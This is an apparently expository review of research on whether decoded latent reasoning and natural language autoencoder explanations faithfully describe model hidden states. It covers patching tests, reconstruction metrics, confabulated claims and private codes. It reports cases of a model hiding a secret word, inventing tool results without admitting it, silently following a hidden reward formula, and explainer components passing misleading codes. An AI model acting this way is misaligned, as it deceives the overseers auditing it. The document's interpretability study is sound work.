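*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It reports that cutting off the sequence of latent thoughts early often changes the answer, that editing the thoughts can steer the answer, and that thoughts moved from one problem to another carry a solution plan with them. It also infers that the early thoughts are critical, because answers change less often when more of them are kept. That inference is weaker, since keeping more early thoughts also means removing fewer thoughts in total.

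The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because whether an answer depends on the latent thoughts seems to vary with the training and the task. Evidence from one system therefore can't establish that another system's decoded text is faithful, so SELR would need its own test.

### Predicting the change in both the text and the answer

If disturbing a latent thought changes the model's answer, that doesn't show that the model used the decoded reasoning, because the disturbance may simply have damaged the model's processing. A better test changes the thought in a way that should produce a particular new answer. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses this kind of test on written reasoning, and counts an intervention as a success only if the model gives the predicted answer. It also runs a standard behavioral test on the same problems to measure how much the two kinds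 of test disagree.

To test decoded reasoning, a researcher would have to predict both the decoded text and the answer. Suppose the model correctly answers a version of the ship problem in which the ship travels 30 miles out and comes back at 6 miles per hour, so the return takes 5 hours. In a second problem, a ship travels 60 miles out, sailing for 3 hours at 20 miles per hour, and comes back at 15 miles per hour, so the return takes 4 hours. The researcher copies the latent thoughts that seem to hold the distance from the second problem into the first, then lets the model compute the remaining latent thoughts and its answer.

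If the model uses the copied distance, it should now divide 60 by 6 and answer 10. This is not the correct answer to either problem, which makes it a good target. An answer of 5 would suggest that the model had ignored the copied latent thoughts, and an answer of 4 that they had carried over the other problem's final answer. The researcher also decodes the latent thoughts after the change and compares the two results:

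| Decoded text | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 miles, 10 hours | 10 | The text and the answer both depend on the distance in the latent thoughts |
| 60 miles, 10 hours | 5 | The decoder reads a distance that the model doesn't use for its answer |
| 30 miles, 5 hours | 10 | The model uses information that the decoder misses |
| 30 miles, 5 hours | 5 | The copied latent thoughts don't hold the distance, or the model recomputes it from the question |

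One success could be luck, so the test needs many pairs of problems. It also needs a control in which the copied latent thoughts come from a different problem with the same distance. The answer should stay at 5. If it changes, the copying itself is disrupting the model. A successful test would support only the claim about the distance, so the other steps in the decoded text would need their own tests.

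Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), in *SCIT*, ran a test of this kind on the answers of latent-reasoning models. In their example, Alice has 7 red balls and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, leaving 13 balls in total. In another problem, she has 11 red balls left after giving some away. If the model adds the 11 from the other problem to the 8 blue balls from its own, it should answer 19.

To find out which part of the model carries this information, Ding and colleagues copied the keys, the values or the current hidden state from one problem to the other and compared the effects. Keys and values are vectors that each layer stores at each position in the text for later positions to use. The key determines how strongly a later position draws on the stored information, and the value contains the information itself.

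In two small GPT-2 models, one trained with CODI and one in the style of SIM-CoT, copying the attention values from the latent thoughts' positions made the predicted answer the model's top choice among a fixed set of answers, typically four, in 99.6% to 100% of cases. Copying only the keys, only the current hidden state, or values from a problem with the same target answer but a different calculation had a much weaker effect. When the CODI model's values were replaced with ones from a random problem, the original answer remained the top choice only 21.1% of the time, so the model needed those values as well as being able to use them.

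This matters for decoding because SELR's decoder reads hidden states, the vectors that the model feeds back to itself. The model computes the stored values at each latent position from the vector it has just fed back, but in most layers it also mixes in information from the question. The question is absent when SELR decodes its latent thoughts, so the same vectors lead to different values. The decoder could therefore miss information that the model used for its answer, or find information that had no effect on the answer. Ding and colleagues ran their main tests on CODI and SIM-CoT models, so how much this matters for SELR is unknown.

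Their results also changed with model size. In several models with 8 billion parameters, copying the keys and values from the latent thoughts' positions never produced the predicted answer, but copying those from the question produced it at least 96.9% of the time. A decoded text could therefore describe these models' latent thoughts perfectly without showing where the answer came from. Ding and colleagues warn against generalizing from their small arithmetic models. They use decoding only to support their other evidence, because recovering information from a state doesn't show that the model used it.

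*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* alters whole latent steps to study how they influence one another and the answer. Ding and colleagues point out that such experiments can show when latent reasoning matters, but not whether the effect comes from the hidden state, the keys or the values.

### Causal Self-Talk

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz described this weakness of decoders in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), before latent reasoning became common. They wrote that decoders show whether information is present in a system's internal state, not whether the system uses it. They distinguished correlational faithfulness, where the system's behavior is consistent with the explanation, from causal faithfulness, where changing the explanation changes the behavior to match. SELR's consistency score is closer to measuring correlational faithfulness.

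An ordinary decoder can't be causally faithful in this sense, because its output doesn't go back into the system. Roy and colleagues first tried feeding the output back as an extra input, but this barely helped because the system's memory already contained everything in the explanation.

Their solution was to sometimes reset the system's memory to an earlier state during training but keep its latest explanation, which they call a message. The system then needed the message to recover what it had lost. One version of the method rewarded the system for doing its task well after a reset. A second trained it to act as it would have without the reset, and a third trained it to rebuild the lost memory.

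The test used a simulated agent and four identical ducks, one in each of four rooms. Each duck had a made-up name, such as "dax" or "kleeg", and the agent had to collect the one named in its instructions. It could learn the names only by visiting the rooms, and the names sometimes changed places between rounds. The decoder reported which room the agent believed each duck was in.

To measure causal faithfulness, Roy and colleagues reset the agent's memory, inserted a message that placed the target duck in a random room, and checked whether the agent went there next. With an ordinary decoder, the agent went there no more often than chance, and feeding the output back raised the rate only slightly. All three versions of Causal Self-Talk raised it substantially. Correlational faithfulness was about the same for all the systems, so a test that only compared explanations with behavior would not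 have shown the difference.

The results were weaker when the messages were sentences such as "The dax is in the blue room". Training on task reward still worked best, but the version that rebuilt the agent's memory either disrupted its learning or had little effect. The experiments also required a full reset to the start of the episode, so the message had to contain everything the agent needed. That is possible for the locations of four ducks, but Roy and colleagues say it is unrealistic in more complex settings.

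Causal Self-Talk gets faithful explanations by changing the system to rely on them, so it doesn't reveal how an existing system works. Applying the same idea to SELR would mean decoding the latent thoughts into text and making the model use that text to produce its answer. The explanation would then help cause the answer, but the model would again have to write out its reasoning and would lose most of the speed advantage of latent reasoning.

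### Using hidden states to check an explanation

Zhao and colleagues compare a decoded hidden state with a text from a dataset. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroFaith*, use decoded hidden states to check the explanation that an ordinary language model gives for its own answer. Asked which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from, a model might answer Sweden and explain that the director was Ingmar Bergman. Bhan and colleagues use a method similar to SelfIE to have the model describe the hidden states it computed while processing the question. They count the explanation as faithful if Bergman appears in at least one of the descriptions.

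More generally, their score is the share of the concepts in an explanation that pass such a check. If an explanation names *p* concepts c₁ to cₚ, and I(c) is a measure of a concept's importance inside the model, then

faithfulness = (number of concepts with I(cᵢ) > 0) / p

The film question has only one intermediate concept, the director, so each explanation scores either 0 or 1. The table gives the results for questions of this kind:

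| Model | Correct answers (%) | Faithful explanations, correct answers (%) | Faithful explanations, incorrect answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1 | 48.4 | 57.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6 | 60.8 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 51.1 | 32.6 |

This measure treats faithfulness and correctness separately. If a model names the wrong director and its hidden states contain the same wrong name, the explanation counts as faithful. The smallest Gemma model had more faithful explanations for its incorrect answers than for its correct ones. SELR's training target and reference texts always contain the correct solution, so they don't allow for an explanation that is faithful but incorrect.

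But the test for these questions only checks whether a concept is present in the hidden states. Bhan and colleagues consider this a strong indication that the model used it, since a model normally has to identify the director before it can name the country. They acknowledge that a model may go straight from the film to the country without identifying the director. For classification tasks, they use a stricter version of the test, which alters the hidden states related to a concept and measures the effect on the answer.

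The check also depends on reliable decoding. A faithful explanation fails if the description leaves out a name that the hidden state contains, and an unfaithful one passes if the describing model adds a likely name by itself. Accepting a match in any of several hidden states makes an accidental match more likely, so it would help to know how often the same search finds a director from a different question.

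*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical standard that doesn't involve hidden states. An observer should predict the model's answers to related questions better with a faithful explanation than without it. This is weaker than showing that the explanation describes the model's computation, but anyone who can run the model can test it.

SELR's ship example would probably do badly by this standard. If the return speed changed from 6 to 10 miles per hour, someone reading the decoded solution would divide 30 by 10 and predict that the model would answer 3. Anyone who can do the arithmetic would predict the same without reading the solution. To be useful, the decoded text would have to help predict when the model gets such questions wrong and what wrong answers it gives.

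## Checking an explanation by rebuilding the hidden state

BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L need a worked solution to compare with the decoded text, and the copying experiments need a problem whose new answer a researcher can predict. Most of what a model processes has neither. For instance, no dataset records what a model's hidden state contains at the end of the first line of a poem.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) checks an explanation against the hidden state itself. Its verbalizer describes the state in words, and its reconstructor tries to rebuild the state from those words. Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The researcher always has the original vector, so this check works at any position in any text.

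### From a state to words and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both parts from copies of the target model, whose hidden states they want to explain. The verbalizer is a full copy with a fixed prompt, which asks for four or five short pieces of text describing a vector and contains a placeholder token. They rescale a hidden state *h* from layer *l* of the target to a fixed length and use it in place of the placeholder's embedding. Heima's decoders receive hidden states in much the same way, but Heima's prompt also includes the question. The NLA prompt includes nothing from the text the target was processing, so any correct detail about that text must come from the state or from a good guess.

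The fixed length matters because an ordinary model never receives a vector from its middle layers as input. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make the vector much longer than a normal embedding. As a rule of thumb, they suggest making it longer than about three quarters of the target's states at that layer. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

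The reconstructor is a copy of the target that keeps only the first *l* layers. It processes the explanation inside a second fixed prompt, which presents the explanation as a text to summarize. The researchers take the layer-*l* state at the last token of this prompt and apply a learned affine map, which multiplies the state by a matrix and adds a vector, to produce the rebuilt state ĥ. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the map is necessary because a model that has just processed a description is in a different state from one that is processing the original text. The map converts the first kind of state into the second.

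Each NLA works at a single layer. For the main tests on Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. An explanation can therefore miss information that the target holds only at other layers.

### Starting from Claude's summaries

Untrained copies of the target can't do either job, and the verbalizer writes nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with supervised training. They cut ordinary texts at random points and record the target's hidden state at the last token. They show each shortened text to Claude Opus 4.5 and ask for the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next.

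One of these texts, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, stops partway through the word "Joseon". Claude's summary covers the need to complete the dynasty's name, the story's move to the next day's cabinet meeting, and the formal chronicle style. The verbalizer learns to write such a summary from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learns to produce the state from the summary.

The check needs no reference text, but training starts with many reference texts that Claude writes from the passage, without access to the hidden state. Claude is instructed to say what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The explanations keep the style of Claude's summaries throughout the later training. When an explanation describes the target's predictions about what comes next, it may do so partly because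 Claude was instructed to include such predictions.

### The reward and the penalty

The second phase of training drops the summaries and uses only hidden states. In each step, the verbalizer writes several explanations *z* for every state in a batch. The reconstructor then tries to rebuild each state, and ordinary regression moves its output closer to the original. At the same time, the verbalizer receives a reward for each explanation, which is higher when the rebuilt state is closer:

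reward(h, z) = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The verbalizer learns from a reward because it outputs discrete words, and backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, cannot pass through the choice of a word. For the open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the GRPO algorithm, which compares several explanations of the same state and makes the better ones more likely.

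In practice, they replace the squared distance in the reward with its logarithm. This keeps the ranking of the explanations and changes only how much the differences between them count. They introduced the logarithm because a few unusually long vectors in one model produced huge errors. They now avoid that problem by rescaling every vector to the same length. Informal tests suggest that training without the logarithm is slower but gives better-written explanations at the same accuracy.

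Because this reward doesn't require readable English, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty:

penalty = β × KL(current verbalizer ‖ verbalizer after supervised training)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The verbalizer loses reward if it writes text that it would have been very unlikely to write at the end of the supervised phase. In some early runs without that phase, the explanations became garbled even as the reconstructions improved.

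The two measures keep the explanations readable, although the writing still gets steadily worse during training. They don't ensure that the explanations are true, and the explanations can still use private codes or quote the original text verbatim.

### Squared error, cosine and FVE

When two vectors have length 1, the squared distance between them depends only on the angle between them:

‖h − ĥ‖² = 2 × (1 − cos(h, ĥ))

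The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward based on this cosine. The reward is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a right angle and −4 for the opposite direction.

A high cosine can be misleading, because the hidden states at one layer usually have a lot in common. A reconstructor that ignored the explanation and always returned the average state could still score well. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) uses that average as its zero point. If h̄ is the average state, then

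FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose a layer's hidden state has only two numbers and the target produces two states, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Their average is (0.8, 0), at a squared distance of 0.36 from each. The reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28) from the two explanations. Each has a cosine of 0.936 with the right state and a squared error of 0.128, so the FVE is 1 − 0.128/0.36, or 0.64. If someone swaps the explanations, the cosine is still 0.6, but the squared error rises to 0.8 and the FVE falls to −1.22. A negative FVE means the reconstructions are worse than the average state would be.

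The gap between cosine and FVE also appears in practice. The Hugging Face page *Qwen2.5-7B NLA Affect AR* describes an experimental reconstructor and reports an average cosine of 0.76 on 200 test explanations, but an FVE of only 0.34. When the developers shuffled the explanations among the states, the FVE dropped to −0.78, but by the formulas above, the average cosine was still about 0.36. This shuffling is equivalent to the mismatched-state control that SELR and Heima lack.

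Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Supervised training typically brought the FVE to 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. An NLA they released for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reaches 0.752 on its training data, according to Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

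An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variation unexplained, and that 30% could include what a researcher most wants to know. The measure gives more weight to directions in which the states vary a lot, even if those directions have little effect on the target's output.

A fairly high FVE doesn't require much insight either. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of the original text and no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. That figure isn't directly comparable with the ones for Claude, but it suggests that an FVE, like a ROUGE-L score, needs a baseline of this kind.

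### What the explanations can predict

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether better reconstruction also makes the explanations more informative. They used five prediction tasks with answers known from the setup, and a grader had to find the answers in the explanations. For example, some explanations revealed a user's gender or occupation when the conversation contained clues to it. In another task, described by Bazzani and Mossing, the target processes about 30 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square always marks the correct option or always marks an incorrect one, and the grader has to determine which from the explanation.

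Performance improved during reinforcement learning for all three Claude models, but some gains were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 explanations went from 83% to 86%, so they had reached nearly all of their final score by the end of the supervised phase. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than the other two throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. The target models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that a lower FVE is harmless, but it is a reason not to use FVE to rank NLAs for different models.

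Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full original text would probably do well on all five tasks. They use the tasks mainly to compare versions of an NLA. The results are good evidence that the explanations contain information from the hidden state, but they don't show whether the target used that information.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested NLAs for four open models on vectors that didn't come from any text. They made each vector by adding and subtracting the hidden states for single words, as in king − man + woman ≈ queen. At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of the explanations contained the target word (here, "queen"), and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The third word alone might suggest the target, as "woman" might suggest "queen", so they also looked only at analogies where the third word's hidden state never produced the target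 on its own. The combined vector still produced it 77% to 82% of the time. The verbalizer therefore seems to respond to the direction of the combined vector, and not just to one of the hidden states used to make it.

It is less clear that training on reconstruction teaches a general skill. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained the Opus 4.6 verbalizer to answer specific questions about a hidden state, such as which language a text is in. The retrained verbalizer did better than a copy of Opus that had no earlier practice with hidden states. But more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and a verbalizer trained only in the supervised phase sometimes did best. Practice in reproducing the words that came just before the hidden state took less compute and was often about as good.

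### Editing an explanation to steer the target

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the content of a hidden state affects the output by editing an explanation and using the reconstructor to turn the edit into a vector.

They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the hidden state at the line break mentioned a rabbit many times, which suggested that the model had already planned the rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

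Δ = AR(edited explanation) − AR(original explanation)

AR is the reconstructor. The subtraction cancels whatever the two versions have in common, including many of the reconstructor's errors. They then added this difference to the target's real hidden state at the line break:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the state. At that strength or above, the lines no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

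This is evidence that the reconstructor responds to the ordinary meaning of the words. If the explanation were only a private code, replacing a few English nouns would be unlikely to move the target toward the matching rhyme. The result also shows that a change in this direction, at this position and layer, can alter the output in a way a person could predict from the edit.

Steering the model toward "mouse" doesn't show that the unaltered model relied on a plan at the line break to write "rabbit", because a strong push might produce "mouse" whether or not the original state held any plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the direction of the whole state with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, possibly because the plan is spread over several positions or matters most at a different layer. On Haiku 3.5, it consistently produced "mouse"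 when the NLA worked at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The evidence for a plan at the line break is therefore stronger for Haiku than for Opus.

In the poem, the edited text contained the word the model then wrote, so the added vector may just have made "mouse" more likely everywhere. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

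The researchers took explanations of the hidden state at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They averaged the resulting vectors over five explanations, added the average at that one position, and repeated this ten times with new explanations. Opus gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, and it always answered with a number. The edit contained no instruction to write an odd number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief about the situation, and that this belief comes before the choice.

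Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the state can affect the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency toward a particular output. This objection seems right, since any of the three would produce the same result. The behavior also changes with small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

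A useful control would be to edit a claim that is known to be false. The explanation of the poem included an invented line about wearing a white jacket. Researchers could change the jacket in the explanation to a hat, add the resulting vector and see whether hats appear in the poem. If they do, the reconstructor can turn words into effective vectors, but successful steering is little evidence that the original words described the state correctly.

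In both experiments, the causal evidence comes from the target's output, not the FVE. Šekrst and Geld stress that the reconstructor can rebuild a state from an explanation that identifies it, even if the explanation is wrong about what the state does.

### Tests based on auditing problems

Bazzani and Mossing designed tests that come closer to measuring what someone investigating a model would want to know. They trained NLAs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and repeated the training three times for each version.

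Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B three tasks: identifying the age group of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, and the first language of a person writing in English. They put each question in 32 wordings. With almost every wording, the model answered more accurately from explanations of its own hidden states than from the text itself. They treat this as evidence that the model has knowledge it can't state. But the verbalizer may have contributed some of that knowledge. It was trained on descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a different model, and could have learned to infer a writer's first language from grammatical details in the state. The tasks also suit only weaker models, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

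**The influence of a hint.** Qwen answers 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marks the correct option in the first 30 and an incorrect option in the last. If Qwen chooses the marked option on the last question but answers correctly when the square is removed, the hint influenced its answer. If it gives the same wrong answer both times, the hint did not influence it. A judge model then uses an explanation of the hidden state at the last square to try to tell the two cases apart. This task is much closer to a test of faithfulness than Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' version, because it concerns why the model gave its answer, while theirs concerns whether the squares mark correct answers, which is a fact about the text.

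In the made-up results task, Qwen has to look up a fact with a broken tool, and the researchers keep the cases in which it invents a result without admitting it. The judge checks the explanations for signs that the model represents the result as false, such as the phrase "mock license records". Scores varied too much between training runs for Bazzani and Mossing to use this task to compare NLAs.

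The researchers added four simpler tests. The first checks whether the explanations reveal a secret word that a model has learned to conceal. The second checks whether they mention a concept that the researchers injected into the model's hidden states at layer 12. The third measures how many of their claims about the text are accurate. The fourth checks whether they mention a plausible way to solve problems from the mathematics dataset MATH, which Qwen has to answer immediately. It need not be the method Qwen used.

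Bazzani and Mossing then tried four changes to the training:

| Change | How it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers | The verbalizer receives states from layers 8 to 35, but the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24 | Better at finding injected concepts and secret words that are clearer in early layers; as good or better on the other tests |
| Earlier positions | The verbalizer also receives one vector that combines the layer-24 states at all earlier positions | Better at dating books; about the same on the other tests |
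| Reward for accuracy | In 50 extra rounds at the end, Claude Opus 4.8 scores the explanations' claims against the text and its likely continuations | Substantially more accurate claims; less sensitive to injected concepts |
| Averaged states | In a quarter of the training examples, the input is an average over 4 to 256 neighboring positions | Better at finding secret words and injected concepts in averaged states |

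The last change, averaging, is meant to save money by letting one explanation cover a long stretch of text. Averaging loses less information when the model spreads that information widely. Explanations mention the secret word mostly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging weakens that signal. Signs of an invented result appear throughout the invented passage, so averaging helps until the window becomes longer than the passage.

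The reward for accuracy worked only as a short final phase of training. When Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training, the explanations contained fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. For instance, the verbalizer wrote about an "academic event or presentation announcement" instead of giving a detailed but partly wrong description of a Korean language program.

An NLA with the first three changes beat the original version on most tests, but not on those for the influence of the hint or the age of a blog's author. Longer training didn't help with these two either. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, the scores for secret words and injected concepts mostly kept rising, while those for dating books and for naming a method on MATH problems fell. Reconstruction kept improving throughout, so after the early rounds,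 better reconstruction didn't always come with a more useful explanation. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that longer training may replace information useful to an investigator with information that does more to rebuild the state.

They suspect that the hidden state contains little information about what the model would have done without the hint. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues (2026), which found that several methods of reading hidden states, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behavior.

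## How false statements pass the rebuilding test

In NLA training, an explanation affects the reward only through the vector that the reconstructor produces from it. Two explanations that lead to the same rebuilt vector get the same reward, even if one is true and the other contains an invented detail. The verbalizer can therefore add a false claim that the reconstructor ignores without lowering the reward. A false claim that happens to move the rebuilt vector closer to the original can even raise it.

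*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an NLA for a Qwen model. The source text gives Jonn Hart as a stage name and Di'Jonn Grizzell as the performer's real name. The explanation correctly describes a sentence about someone's real name, but it gives the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead. Two of the invented surnames end like the real one, so they may have helped the reconstructor despite being wrong.

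To see how common such errors are, Lek and colleagues had a language model split explanations into single claims and compare each claim with the source text. The explanations came from four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims either contradicted the text or had no support in it. Some of the unsupported claims may still be accurate, since a description of what the model expects next can't be checked against the text so far. The explanations were also informative enough for a judge that saw nothing else to pick the true continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time.

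Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models and found that the share of unsupported and contradicted claims rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims for their Claude NLAs. Lek and colleagues also report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between the FVE and a "confabulation index", but half of that index measures writing defects, so the correlations don't show how closely the false claims alone follow reconstruction.

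### Flipping one claim at a time

Comparing claims with the source text shows which ones are false, but not which ones the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measures that dependence by changing one claim at a time. The measurement starts with a normalized reconstruction score for the explanation *z*:

r(z) = (cos(h, ĥ) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average cosine between rebuilt states and the hidden states of other examples. A score of 0 is chance level and 1 is a perfect reconstruction. A language model then flips one claim *c*, for instance by replacing one person's name with another, and leaves the rest of the explanation alone. The claim's grounding is the resulting drop in the score:

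grounding(c) = r(z) − r(z with c flipped)

A claim counts as grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. Grounding depends only on what the reconstructor responds to, so the threshold can admit false claims and exclude true ones.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the edits. One model Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. It often rewrote neighboring text along with the claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. The model Dingeto used for the audit made valid edits 99.3% of the time.

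Dingeto audited Anthropic's released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B on ordinary web text. The explanations had an average reconstruction score of 0.84. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from them, and the flip test found that very few were grounded:

| Drop required to count as grounded | Grounded claims (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 |

At the middle threshold, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5% to 2.9%. Noise is unlikely to explain much of this, since 95% of the flips that carried no signal changed the score by less than 0.017. For nearly all of these claims, then, replacing the detail with a false one had no clear effect on a score that users might take as a sign of accuracy. BLEU-4 has a similar weakness, as it barely penalized the wrong distance in the ship example.

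Dingeto treats the 2% as a lower bound because the reconstruction score responds weakly even to information that is in the hidden state. In one control, Dingeto added candidate topics to the explanations and ranked them by the score. When a topic was known to be in the state, this ranking recovered it only 28% of the time. If the flip test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would be about 8%. This estimate is rough because finding a topic and flipping a detail are different tasks, but even at 8%, most of the claims would be ungrounded.

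Repetition could also hide some grounding. An explanation may repeat a fact, as the one for the carrot poem repeated the rabbit. If the researcher flips only one mention, the reconstructor can still get the fact from the others.

### Gist and specific facts

If single details matter so little, something else in the explanation must support the score of 0.84. Dingeto changed whole explanations in several ways and ran the results through the same reconstructor:

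| Change to the explanation | Reconstruction score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Function words masked | 0.72 |
| Synonyms substituted | 0.70 |
| Words shuffled | 0.32 |
| Content words masked | 0.04 |

The reconstructor depends on the content words, but it does nearly as well when they are replaced with words of similar meaning. Masking all the content words removes both the details and the general subject, so the last row alone can't show which of them matters more. Together with the flip test, though, it suggests the score comes mainly from the gist of the explanation, such as its topic and kind of text.

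The verbalizer may get details wrong because the hidden state doesn't contain them. Dingeto trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a vector. After correcting for chance, the probes recovered about 6% of specific facts at a single position, compared with 18% for gist. Averaging the states over many positions raised the figure for gist to about 50%. A verbalizer that has learned to write names and quotations will probably make them up when the state contains only the topic.

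Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and other layers may hold some of the missing facts. For 316 false claims, Dingeto multiplied the hidden state by the language model head and checked whether the correct word was among the model's top 50 predictions. It was there 0.6% of the time at the layer the NLA reads and 10.1% of the time at a later layer. Reading later layers might recover some of the details, but not most.

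Neither selecting among the verbalizer's explanations nor changing its training solved the problem. When a separate judge chose the most truthful of five explanations, the rate of false claims fell only from 75% to 69%. Dingeto also trained the verbalizer with a reward for grounding, but the reward rose mainly because the verbalizer rearranged and merged its sentences. The independent audit of single claims showed no improvement.

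The training objective can also fail to reward the verbalizer for a true claim that would inform a reader. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with four equally likely hidden states that point right, left, up and down. An explanation may correctly narrow the choice to right or left, but those two directions average to zero, as all four do, so the reconstructor's expected squared error is 2 with or without the explanation.

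Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the hidden state along with the explanation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy vector lies between right and up, the claim that the state is horizontal now helps the reconstructor. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in usefulness from ordinary training, while unsupported claims grew less and the writing had fewer defects. It still rewards explanations for predicting the hidden state, not for being true of the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that it may also reward unsupported wording.

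### Private codes

The false claims discussed so far are mostly ones that the reconstructor ignores, but Dingeto also found false claims that it relies on. To study them, Dingeto built a synthetic setting in which the correct content of every hidden state is known. Small language models learned to write stories from a template with five slots: a name, a place, an object, an activity and something found at the end. An NLA then explained a hidden state taken from each story after the first three slots and before the last two.

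In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. Later she juggles and finds a bead. The table shows the explanation from an ordinary NLA, which had a reconstruction score of 0.94:

| Slot | Story | Explanation | Drop in score when flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

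The only correct word hardly affects the reconstruction, while three of the wrong ones do. These three wrong words are private codes, false words that the verbalizer and reconstructor have learned to use as signals. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the object is a compass, and the reconstructor might learn to read "mirror" as "compass". The rebuilt state would be accurate, but a person reading the text would think the object was a mirror.

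Dingeto reads the hidden state before the story reaches the activity, so the state can't contain the word "paint". Yet flipping this word lowers the score more than flipping any other. The two models must be using its slot to pass on information about something else.

Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, across this scenario and a similar one set in a marketplace. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true claims. A reward based on reconstruction doesn't discourage such codes, because they improve the reconstruction.

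Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the original reconstructor with an independent one, which had never trained on the verbalizer's output. It had learned the words' ordinary meanings in the stories, but not the conventions that the verbalizer and the original reconstructor had developed. In the slots with codes, the grounding rate fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

True claims remained grounded under the new reconstructor, so it could still use accurate wording, and the drop doesn't seem to come from a weak reconstructor failing to use the explanation at all. Dingeto also trained an independent reconstructor on different sentence templates that shared only the slot words, and the rates changed by no more than about 0.05. The codes therefore seem specific to the original pair.

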